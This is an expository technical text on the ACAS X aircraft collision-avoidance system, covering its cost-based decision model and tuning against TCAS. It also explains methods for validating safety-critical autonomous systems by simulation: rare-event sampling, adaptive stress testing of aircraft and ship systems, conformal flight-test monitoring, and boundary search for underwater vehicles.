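Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory developed the new approach for the FAA. They describe an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Kochenderfer (2011) sets out a simplified version in which the two aircraft approach head-on and the system makes a decision every second.

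A state consists of five quantities: the altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they pass, and the current advisory, including how long the pilot will take to respond to it. The computer cannot handle every possible value, so it divides the altitude into steps of 100 feet and also divides the vertical speeds and the time into steps. This gives 21 altitudes, 21 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 41 times and 23 advisory states, or about 8.7 million combinations.

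The actions are to give no advisory or to tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Once an advisory is in force, the system can end it, strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction.

Transition probabilities describe what may happen in the next second. Until the pilot responds to an advisory, both aircraft drift up or down with small random accelerations. In the simplified model, the pilot always responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds and to a later one after three. ACAS X uses a range of possible delays because radar recordings show that pilots' response times vary.

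The last part of the model is the cost function, which gives each event a number, so that the best action is the one with the lowest expected total. The central event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Kochenderfer's report gives these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Issuing an alert | 0.01 |
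| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

The negative cost is a small reward that encourages the system to end an alert once the danger has passed. An alert that lasts 30 seconds forfeits 0.003 in reward, on top of the 0.01 cost of issuing it. Strengthening costs less than reversing because the manoeuvre is less severe. Kochenderfer admits that the values were "chosen somewhat arbitrarily", apart from setting the cost of an alert low relative to that of a near collision. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to think in relative costs, and suggest that designers could instead decide how safe the system must be and then look for the alert cost that achieves it.

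### Working backwards from the collision

The computer finds the best action for every state by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards one second at a time. Let *J*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) be the lowest expected total cost from state *s* when *k* decisions remain. The calculation starts from *J*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) = 0 and repeats

*J*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) = min<sub>*a*</sub> [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *J*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*s*′) ]

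Here *C*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, and *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the next state will be *s*′. For each action, the computer adds the immediate cost to the average cost of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. It stores each total and marks the action with the lowest total as the best.

An example with invented numbers shows how changing the alert cost can change the correct advice. Suppose two aircraft have reached the last second at which an alert could still help. The chance of a near collision is 0.001 if the system alerts and 0.005 if it waits. A near collision costs 1, so these chances are also expected costs. If an alert costs 0.01, the expected cost of alerting is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, while the expected cost of waiting is 0.005. Waiting is therefore correct, even though it makes a near collision five times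 as likely. If the engineers lower the alert cost to 0.002, the expected cost of alerting falls to 0.003 and alerting becomes correct.

The aircraft and the probabilities are the same in both cases, and the correct advice differs only because someone assigned a different cost to an alert. An alert is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than the alert's cost. At the published cost of 0.01, that means accepting up to a hundred alerts to prevent one near collision. A pilots' union that considers this too many, or a regulator that considers it too few, has to dispute the value of 0.01 rather than the arithmetic.

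The computer then uses this result to calculate costs one second earlier. With the higher alert cost, the state in the example has an expected cost of 0.005. If waiting one second earlier leads to that state with probability 0.2, and otherwise to states with no further cost, then waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. Reusing results lets the computer account for every possible path without listing them all. There are more paths than particles in the universe, but a desktop computer in 2012 could fill the table in about ten minutes.

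In flight, ACAS X chooses its advice by looking up stored costs. Its sensors are imperfect, so each second it assigns probabilities to several possible states and averages the costs over them. A system that used only the most likely state could ignore a serious danger because the aircraft was slightly more likely to be safe. In an example Castle gave, staying silent had a cost of 0.8 and levelling off a cost of 0.1, so the system told the pilot to level off.

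### Surprising advice in the table

No engineer wrote the individual entries in the table, so the developers plotted them to see what the system would do. If the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best action is often to wait, because small random movements will soon put one aircraft above the other, and an alert issued before then may send the pilot the wrong way. TCAS has no such delay, and according to the 2012 paper by Kochenderfer and colleagues, this behaviour surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

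The plots showed another gap in the alerts, in the last five seconds before the aircraft pass. The simplified model assumes the pilot responds after exactly five seconds, so an alert in this period could not help and would only add the cost of alerting. A real pilot might respond sooner, so an alert might still prevent a collision. If the model includes some chance of a faster response, the computed advice is to alert in those last seconds too.

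Both gaps looked wrong to an expert but were optimal according to the model. The early one improved on human practice, while the late one came from a false assumption. As with the Remote Agent's planner, checking the output against the model that produced it could not have revealed this difference, so finding it required people who knew how pilots behave.

### Retuning the costs

Holland and colleagues, all three pilots, describe fifteen months of work on ACAS Xa, the variant intended for large airliners. The team produced nine versions of its table. All nine were substantially safer than TCAS in simulation, which was the most important measure, but the first version's advice was still unacceptable.

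The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The 2011 model allowed a pilot three seconds to respond to a reversal, so a real crew could hardly have begun one manoeuvre before hearing the opposite command. The first version also issued 54 per cent more altitude crossings, which are advisories that take an aircraft through the other's altitude before they pass. Many of these were soon reversed, because the system recalculated each second and crossing no longer came out as the best choice.

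No airline crew ever received this advice. The team judged it by what pilots had said during the original development of TCAS, when they singled out reversals and crossings as needing special care. A reversal may confuse pilots, and they are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, even when that is safest. A crossing can also contradict the clearance a controller has given. The team also examined hundreds of encounters individually and tried different versions in a flight deck simulator.

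From this, the team defined when a reversal is acceptable: only if the other aircraft manoeuvred after the first advisory and created an unsafe chase. Otherwise, the system should have given different advice initially. This rule is an ordinary test oracle based on expert judgement, and the team used it to correct the costs that were supposed to define the right answer.

To reduce reversals, the team raised the cost of the first one and gave any further reversal in the same encounter an infinite cost. An infinite cost is a ban, so the system again contained at least one hand-written rule, now expressed as a cost. The first three versions had also issued more climbs and descents than TCAS, although fewer alerts overall. The team raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised speed. Later versions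 replaced many climbs and descents with milder advice, such as levelling off.

### The comparison with TCAS

The final version did better than TCAS on most of the team's measures:

| Measure | Change from TCAS | Encounters simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a near mid-air collision | 59% lower | Millions, generated from a statistical model |
| All alerts | 59% or 50% fewer | More than 100,000, recorded in real traffic |
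| Disruptive climbs and descents | 28% fewer | The same recorded encounters |
| Altitude crossings | 53% fewer | The same recorded encounters |
| Reversals | 65% or 68% fewer | The same recorded encounters |

Where the table gives two figures, the paper reports both without explaining the difference.

The risk figure comes from Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a simulation many times with randomly drawn conditions. Near collisions are too rare in recorded traffic to count directly, so the team drew encounters from a model based on nine months of US radar data. For every 100 near collisions that would happen with no system on board, 3.60 would happen with TCAS and 1.48 with ACAS X. Of these, TCAS itself would cause about 1.6 and ACAS X about 0.8 by sending an aircraft the wrong way. Both systems faced identical encounters and the same standard model of how pilots respond, so the comparison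 is fair, but it doesn't show how either would perform with crews who respond differently. Random encounters can also miss very rare failures, which engineers look for with a directed search called adaptive stress testing.

The other figures come from replaying recorded encounters near busy US airports. The replays show how the advice would fit real traffic, but the sample favours ACAS X in one respect. According to the 2012 paper, TCAS had issued an alert in each of these encounters, so the replays show every alert that ACAS X would avoid but not those it would issue where TCAS had issued none. The reduction across all traffic could therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

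One of these encounters shows how the two systems differ. An aircraft was descending towards another that was climbing, and both were about to level off 500 feet apart. TCAS told the pilots to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb, and then to level off. ACAS X waited a little longer and told them to level off, which they already planned to do.

ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its advisories 6 per cent more often. The team had required it to match or beat TCAS on every measure, but explained this exception by how the two systems give advice. ACAS X starts with the mildest safe advice and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and then weakens it. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, and ACAS X did so 14 times. The explanation is reasonable,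 but people again had to decide that the worse result did not matter.

An earlier version had a more serious weakness. When aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways, it issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS. The developers had not included such approaches in the model, so the system treated two aircraft flying side by side towards neighbouring runways as a threat. The developers then added a separate table, ACAS Xo, which applies only to an aircraft that the pilot selects, while ACAS Xa still guards against all the others.

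### Flight tests and current use

The developers flew 279 scripted encounters during two major flight tests. For safety, they flew only encounters in which the aircraft would stay well apart whatever the system advised, so the flights could not confirm the reduction in risk. They used the flights to check the simulations against real results, hear what pilots thought of the alerts and find performance problems.

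In the operational evaluation that followed, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary, unscripted traffic. Katz and colleagues report that, as a result, the developers had to update the logic for the early "Traffic, Traffic" warnings and adjust the software that tracks other aircraft. Neither correction concerned the choice between climbing and descending, which had received most of the attention during tuning. Nine months was long enough to show whether the alerts were acceptable in daily use, but far too short to measure the risk of collision, since jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision in every 650 million flight hours.

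ACAS Xa now has published international standards and an FAA technical order that specifies what manufacturers should build. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives operators guidance on both ACAS Xa and TCAS. Airlines do not have to switch. In an October 2025 review, Katz and colleagues still describe TCAS as the mandated system and expect it to remain in service long after ACAS X arrives. The two systems therefore have to work together. When an aircraft using one meets an aircraft using the other, the systems exchange messages so that they do not send both aircraft the same way.

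Other versions of ACAS X cover drones and helicopters, which cannot always climb as fast as an airliner and may need advice to turn instead. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in nine years. Katz and colleagues say TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with a version called ACAS Xr.

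## Searching simulation for the most likely mid-air collisions

The ACAS X team estimated collision risk by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing millions of random encounters and counting the near collisions. This works as long as some occur, but the safer a system is, the longer a tester has to wait for one. A tester who has seen none still has to determine what that result shows about the risk.

### What clean runs can prove

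Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As with accident-free driving hours, a tester sets this equal to 0.05 to find the largest *p* that a clean record still allows:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

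*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* runs without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. For the Remote Agent's 3,000 clean runs on Earth, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 runs. The bound holds only if the test runs resemble real use. If the timing of events in flight differed from that on the ground, the bound does not apply to the probability of a deadlock in space.

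Estimating a failure probability takes many more runs than putting a bound on it. If each of *n* runs fails with probability *p*, the tester expects *np* failures, and the actual count will typically be off by about √(*np*), a relative error of 1/√(*np*). Reducing that error to 10 per cent takes about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states the same rule in powers of ten, with 10<sup>*r*+2</sup> samples needed for a failure probability near 10<sup>−*r*</sup>. An event with a probability of one in a billion would need 100 billion runs.

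### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in reality and then correcting for the difference. Let *p*(*x*) be the real probability of conditions *x*, and *q*(*x*) their probability in the simulator. Each failure then counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1, and the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

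where *f* is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it does not.

In an invented example, one aircraft dives steeply in one real encounter in 1,000, and the tester makes it dive in half of 10,000 simulated encounters. Of those 5,000 dives, 100 end in a near collision, and no other encounter does. Each near collision counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, or 2 near collisions in 100,000 encounters. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester would have expected about ten dives and would probably have seen no near collisions.

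The method depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. One test problem in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) has three separate regions of failure, and one of the methods compared missed the third, so its estimate was wrong. Similarly, a tester who makes dives common will learn little about near collisions caused by sharp turns. A partial safeguard is to draw some runs from the ordinary conditions, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does. If a fraction α of the runs comes from the distribution that favours failures and the rest from the ordinary one, no run can have a weight greater than 1/(1 − α). With an even split, the limit is 2, so a single unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate.

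### Rewarding the most likely failure

Importance sampling estimates a system's failure rate, but an engineer repairing the system needs to know how it fails. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists three goals for a tester: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding any failure is often too easy to be useful. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane too late for any driver, human or machine, to avoid a crash.

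Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe using the method on prototypes of ACAS X. They were part of the team validating the system and passed their findings to its developers.

Their simulator contained two aircraft, both carrying the same prototype. It drew the starting positions and speeds from a statistical model of real air traffic, and these stayed fixed during each search. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed a first advisory after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. Only the pilots' manoeuvres remained random. When pilots were not following an advisory, the simulator drew their changes of speed, climb and turn from the traffic model each second. When they were following one, they climbed or descended as advised, but their turns and changes of speed were still random. Lee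 and colleagues call these random inputs disturbances.

The failure event was again a near mid-air collision, within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search had to find the sequence of disturbances *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, … that ended in this event and had the highest probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. It did so by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher total reward. The reward had three parts:

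- a fixed amount *R* if the encounter ended in a near collision;
- −*d* if it ended without one, where *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest;
- log *p*(*x*) for each step, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of that step's disturbance.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total is also the most probable. The following invented encounters have three steps each, with *R* set to zero:

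| Encounter | Outcome | Probability of each step | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near collision | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −6.9 |
| B | Near collision | 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 | −6.0 |
| C | Miss by 700 feet | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −700.3 |
| D | Miss by 2,000 feet | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −2,000.3 |

Until the search finds a near collision, the miss distance guides it from encounters like D towards encounters like C. After that, the probabilities guide it instead, and B scores higher than A even though B contains one very unlikely step. The reward does not depend on whether the aircraft pass 90 feet apart or hit each other.

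The search works only if a near collision always scores higher than a miss. In a long encounter, the log-probabilities of the steps can add up to a large negative number, so a likely miss might outscore an unlikely near collision. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) deal with this in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* by subtracting a large penalty from every sequence that ends without a failure.

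### Searching with random seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that kept an internal record of each encounter. The search could not read that record or return the program to an earlier moment to try something else.

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling only the random numbers. A simulator takes its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. At each second of the encounter, the search supplied a seed, and the simulator used it to draw the pilots' next actions. The simulator returned only the probability of those actions, whether a near collision had occurred, and the miss distance. To return to the twentieth second, the search restarted the simulator and replayed the seeds that had led there.

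The possible sequences of seeds form a tree that branches at every second. The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, explored it by running one simulated encounter after another:

1. From the first second onwards, it chose among the seeds it had already tried at that point. It picked the one with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N*/*m*), where *Q* is the average total reward that followed that seed, *N* is the number of visits to that point, *m* is the number of times it had tried the seed, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours seeds it had rarely tried.
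2. From time to time it added a new seed. After *N* visits to a point, it allowed about 0.5 × *N*<sup>0.85</sup> seeds there, so 100 visits allowed about 25. Without a limit, it would have tried a new seed every time and learned nothing about the old ones.
3. When it reached a sequence that was not yet in the tree, it added that sequence and completed the encounter with seeds chosen at random.
4. It then updated the averages for the seeds it had used in the tree, and kept a separate record of the best encounter so far.

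Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated actions, so the search cannot make a turn slightly sharper by changing a seed slightly. It can only record which seeds led to dangerous situations. But using seeds means the tester doesn't need to know how the system under test works, and anyone can reproduce a failure exactly by replaying its list of seeds.

### Near collisions between two aircraft

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, running 2,000 simulations of each, and found a near collision in 18. Because the search steered the pilots towards failure, this does not mean that ACAS X fails in 18 per cent of encounters. In the other 82, a near collision may have been impossible from the starting position, or the search may have missed one.

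In a comparison on a laptop, the tree search and plain Monte Carlo simulation ran for the same amount of time. The tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while plain simulation found none at any of the run lengths tried.

They then sorted the near collisions by hand:

| Group | What happened | Why it is unlikely in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing during the delay | The aircraft crossed in altitude after the advice but before the pilot acted on it | The manoeuvres had to be precisely timed |
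| High turn and vertical rates | In one case, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast | The two rarely occur together |
| Moving against the advice | A pilot flew the opposite way during the delay and then obeyed | Pilots do not normally do this |
| Sudden manoeuvre | Two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes, and one abruptly climbed or dived towards the other just before they passed | Pilots do not normally fly so aggressively |

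The groups overlap because most of the near collisions had several causes. In one near collision from the first group, ACAS X advised the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. In the five seconds before the pilot responded, that aircraft sank below the other, so climbing brought the two closer together. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot took another three seconds to respond, and the near collision happened 36 seconds into the encounter. The two aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to avoid it.

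The model gives this encounter a probability density of 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, which can be used only to compare its likelihood with that of other encounters, not as the probability that it will happen. The comparison is rough if the encounters have different lengths, because a longer encounter's density is the product of more densities.

### Three aircraft

In a second set of 100 searches, three aircraft started at equal distances around a circle and flew towards its centre. Twenty-five of these searches found near collisions. The researchers chose this arrangement themselves instead of drawing it from traffic data, so the figure cannot be compared with the 18 for two aircraft.

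Some of these near collisions revealed a weakness in the system. Aircraft coordinate their advisories in pairs, so when three meet, one of them may receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level, and the others pass above and below it. In the encounters the search found, all three received conflicting messages, so each got the same instruction and none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew this could happen, and the teams responsible for both systems were working on it.

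This is emergent behaviour in the strict sense. Each exchange of messages works correctly for the two aircraft involved, and the failure appears only when three exchanges happen at once, so testing with two aircraft would never have revealed it.

In other three-aircraft encounters, one aircraft was caught between one below it and another descending from above. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether any satisfactory way out existed. The simulator recorded a failure, but a tester could not have said what ACAS X should have advised instead.

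### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

An airline or regulator replacing one system with another will also want to know whether the new one fails in any situation where the old one did not. Differential adaptive stress testing searches for these cases by running two simulators, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, from the same starting position with the same seeds. The search scores each outcome as before, subtracts the TCAS score from the ACAS X score, and adds the log-probabilities from both simulators. The total is therefore highest when ACAS X has a near collision and TCAS keeps the aircraft far apart.

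With the same seed, the simulated pilots fly identically in two encounters only while the encounters match. Once the systems give different advice, the pilots can act differently, so part of a difference in outcome may come from the pilots.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best encounters from each, which made 27,000. They then swapped the systems and repeated the search:

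| System that fails | System that does not | Near collisions in 27,000 encounters | Starting positions that led to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

They find it reassuring that the search found 39 per cent more near collisions for TCAS, in line with earlier Monte Carlo results. The number of starting positions is a better comparison, because up to ten near collisions can come from the same position and differ only in detail. TCAS had near collisions from more than twice as many starting positions, but both counts are small and neither measures how often the encounters happen in real traffic.

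The individual cases were more useful to the designers. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X instructed its pilot to level off, but too late. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted both aircraft earlier and kept them apart. ACAS X delays alerts to spare pilots unnecessary ones, and here the delay led to a near collision. Lee and colleagues leave it to the designer to weigh this risk against the benefit of fewer unnecessary alerts.

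TCAS had a different problem in one encounter, where two aircraft approached almost head-on and TCAS issued its advice just as they crossed in altitude. Following the advice brought them back together. TCAS then reversed it, but because of the response delay, the aircraft had already crossed again by the time the pilots acted, and the third crossing was a near collision. ACAS X advised the aircraft to cross slightly earlier and did not reverse its advice.

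### Faults in the system and faults in the simulator

A near collision in a simulator can result from the system under test or from the way the simulator represents the world. The cases in which pilots flew against the advice are an example. For the first five seconds after an advisory, the simulated pilot kept flying the manoeuvres drawn from the traffic model, and the search chose those draws, so it could make a pilot dive for five seconds after ACAS X had issued an advisory to climb. ACAS X still resolved most such encounters, and in most of the others the pilot had to manoeuvre very aggressively to cause a near collision.

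Dismissing the whole group would be a mistake, however, because a real pilot flew against the advice over Überlingen, following a controller instead. The simulator had no controllers. A tester who wanted to study that danger would need a model of how pilots respond to conflicting instructions.

The sudden manoeuvres were even less likely in reality than in the model. A pilot who has heard the "Traffic, Traffic" warning is less likely to climb abruptly into another aircraft's path, but the simulator did not include this effect.

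A simulation can also miss faults because of what it leaves out. The stress tests were unlikely to reveal the problems with early warnings and aircraft tracking that later came up in operational flying, because the simulated pilots ignored the warnings and the simulated sensors had no noise.

### When nobody knows the true distribution

All these methods assume that the tester knows how probable each set of conditions is. Sparrow and colleagues reject this assumption for autonomous systems, even when there is no enemy, and conclude that statistical sampling will not work. An enemy makes the probabilities even harder to know, because it looks for conditions that the system handles badly. If Sparrow and colleagues are right, the 3/*n* bound, importance sampling and the "most likely" failure all depend on probabilities that the tester has made up.

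Civil aviation has a fairly good answer because it has so much data. Katz and colleagues explain how researchers turned the radar recordings behind ACAS X into a model of encounters. One statistical network describes how encounters begin, and another describes how they change from one second to the next. Both preserve the links between quantities, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. When there is too little data, as there may be for new types of aircraft, modellers have to rely on expert judgement. They face a similar problem with a military drone on its first mission.

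Even with good data, the answer depends on which encounters the tester draws. Lee and colleagues list results for three sets. In the largest, with 75 million encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 per cent compared with TCAS, from 4.4 to 3.6 in 10,000. The reduction was about 20 per cent in a set of 6 million encounters, and 54 per cent, from 411 to 187 in 10,000, in a set of 100,000 much more dangerous ones. Any figure for the improvement therefore has to specify the traffic it applies to. But ACAS X did better in all three sets, so the choice of encounters seems to affect the size of the difference much more than the ranking of the two systems.

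Sparrow and colleagues suggest searching the state space efficiently for problem areas, although they warn that this may not be enough. Adaptive stress testing is such a search, and some of its results hold even if the assumed probability distribution is wrong. If the simulator represents the aircraft and the software correctly, a sequence of events that ends in a near collision does so however likely it is. The conflicting messages among three aircraft are a fault even if nobody knows how often three aircraft converge. But with a wrong distribution, testers can't tell which failures to repair first.

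Koren and colleagues make the stronger claim that finding the most likely failure puts a bound on all the others, because each is at most as likely. This is true of each failure separately, but a million different failures with a probability of one in a billion each would together have a probability of one in 1,000. The bound also requires the search to have found the most likely failure overall, and Koren and colleagues concede that the search can stop at one that is only the most likely of its kind. They call the method "not a silver bullet" and say that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

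### Stress testing a ship

Engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) reports that NASA centres are exploring related methods for highly autonomous spacecraft. It also warns that simulations can quickly produce more output than engineers can review.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a ship's collision avoidance system. The search controlled two other ships to try to cause a collision. In earlier work of this kind, the search could change a ship's acceleration at short, regular intervals, and the ships sometimes behaved like guided missiles. Sitorus and colleagues let the search choose only a ship's next waypoint, and only when the ship had reached the previous one.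 Every waypoint also had to bring the ship closer to its destination.

The researchers trained a neural network that could be used on any encounter, instead of searching each one from scratch. The network caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic situations. This mostly confirmed a weakness they already knew about, which was that the system under test could respond to only one ship at a time.

They then changed the system so that it avoided other ships by turning to port instead of starboard. The same network now caused collisions in only 19 of 100 situations, but after more training with both versions of the system, it caused collisions in 55. Most of the apparent improvement arose because the network had learned to exploit the old behaviour, so a tester who stopped at the first result might have overestimated how safe the new version was.

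A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. In two of the situations, the other ships were too slow, too far away or on the wrong course to reach the ship under test. In another, the ship under test was so fast that two of the three training methods found no collision. The third method found one by sending another ship far out to the side and then turning it sharply.

### Warning a test pilot in time

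Simulated failures can also help during a live test. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor for pilots flying demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. It is meant to tell the pilot to abort 0.25 seconds before the aircraft breaks a safety limit.

They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. Each run used a different aircraft, with characteristics drawn at random from a known range. A run counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. They continued until they had 50 unsafe runs and some safe ones.

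In flight, the monitor would use the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second later. It would then score that state by whether it lies closer to the safe or the unsafe examples, with low scores meaning danger. To set the alarm, Feldman and colleagues rank the 50 unsafe runs from lowest to highest score. If the real aircraft is about to break the limit, and is another draw from the same range as those runs, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 places before, between and after the 50. An alarm set at the 46th score will catch at least 46 out of 51 such flights, or 90 per cent. In further simulations, the monitor missed no more unsafe flights than this method allows.

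The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires the real aircraft to come from the range that the engineers simulated, which is the objection Sparrow and colleagues raised. An aircraft with a damaged rudder, or one that handles unlike anything the engineers expected, falls outside that range. The guarantee also limits only the share of unsafe flights that the monitor misses, not the number of flights that will be unsafe. A quarter of a second is also very little time for a pilot to react. A test pilot ready to abort will react faster than an airline pilot surprised by an alert, but the ACAS X model allowed airline pilots five seconds.

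### Defining failure first

A simpler monitor, which compared the predicted sideways acceleration with the 0.5 g limit, did better than the one Feldman and colleagues proposed. They point out that this works only when someone can express the limit as a formula. Their own monitor can instead learn from examples, but it still needs an engineer or a pilot to label the unsafe ones after the fact.

Adaptive stress testing and Monte Carlo simulation also need someone to define failure first. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) calls the lack of dependable test oracles the main obstacle to testing autonomous systems.

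Aviation already had such a criterion in the near mid-air collision, which is itself a proxy for an actual collision. Katz and colleagues estimate that the chance of a near collision being an actual collision is less than one in ten. The distances of 500 and 100 feet reflect the size of typical crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones. With smaller distances, some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found would have counted as misses.

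The definition of failure also determines what the search does not detect. Suppose ACAS X reversed its advice ten times in one encounter and the aircraft then passed 600 feet apart. The search would record only a miss of 600 feet, unless someone had also specified when a reversal counts as a failure.

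## Finding where an unmanned vessel changes its behaviour before sea trials

A search can target near mid-air collisions because they are failures by any standard, but many missions have no such clear failure to search for. If an unmanned underwater vehicle turns for home with one survey area left to visit, it may have avoided running out of fuel, or it may have turned back too early. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, use this as an example of a decision that an engineer has to judge. Their method finds the conditions under which the vehicle's behaviour changes, and an engineer judges the behaviour afterwards.

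Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed a tool for choosing tests as part of a program for US military test ranges called the Range Adversarial Planning Tool. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* that ranges can run very few live tests. Experts usually write these by hand, one for each behaviour, and Mullins (2018) points out in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* that it is hard to predict what a vehicle will do when several goals compete. The tool therefore looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in test conditions makes the vehicle behave differently. Far from any boundary, the vehicle will almost surely succeed or almost surely fail, so a live test there reveals little.

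### Choosing the next simulation

An engineer first describes the mission with a few parameters and decides how to score it. In the 2017 study, a simulated vehicle had to cross a two-kilometre area to a goal and then reach a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, had two parameters each, one for north-south position and one for east-west, making six in total. Two scores recorded whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it reached the recovery point.

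The tool simulates a first batch of missions and fits a statistical model to the results. The 2017 version used a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of an untried mission and becomes less certain the more that mission differs from those already simulated. The tool then picks missions for which this product is large:

(slope of the predicted score)<sup>*g*</sup> × (uncertainty)<sup>*v*</sup>

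A steep slope suggests a boundary, and the uncertainty term stops the tool from running nearly the same mission repeatedly. The engineer sets *g* and *v* to balance the two.

Fitting a Gaussian process to ten times as many missions takes about a thousand times as long. Mullins therefore developed a faster version that scores a candidate mission using only the nearest missions already simulated, multiplying their disagreement by their average distance from the candidate. For outcomes such as success and failure, disagreement is the share of pairs of neighbours with different outcomes. If two of four neighbours succeeded and two failed, four of the six pairs differ, so the disagreement is 0.67. At an average distance of 0.1, and with the exponents on both factors set to 1, the mission scores 0.067. A mission twice as far from its neighbours, three of which succeeded and one of which failed,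 scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the tool runs it first.

A mission scores zero if its neighbours all succeeded, however far away they are. The search can therefore miss a small pocket of failure surrounded by successes unless an early run happens to land in it. Spreading some runs evenly over the whole range reduces this risk, and Mullins later spread a fifth of the simulations for a sea trial this way.

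### A barrier across the route

An invented example shows what the search finds. A vessel has to travel 1,000 metres due east, and a thin barrier 200 metres long lies across its path at the halfway point. The vessel goes round whichever end is nearer to its straight course. A second obstacle, which it cannot detect in advance, adds 300 metres to the northern route. The tester varies the position of the barrier's centre and the vessel's battery range.

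| Run | Barrier's centre | Battery range | Route | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m south | 1,200 m | North | 1,307 m | Runs out |
| 2 | 40 m north | 1,200 m | South | 1,007 m | Arrives |
| 3 | 40 m south | 1,500 m | North | 1,307 m | Arrives |
| 4 | 40 m north | 1,500 m | South | 1,007 m | Arrives |
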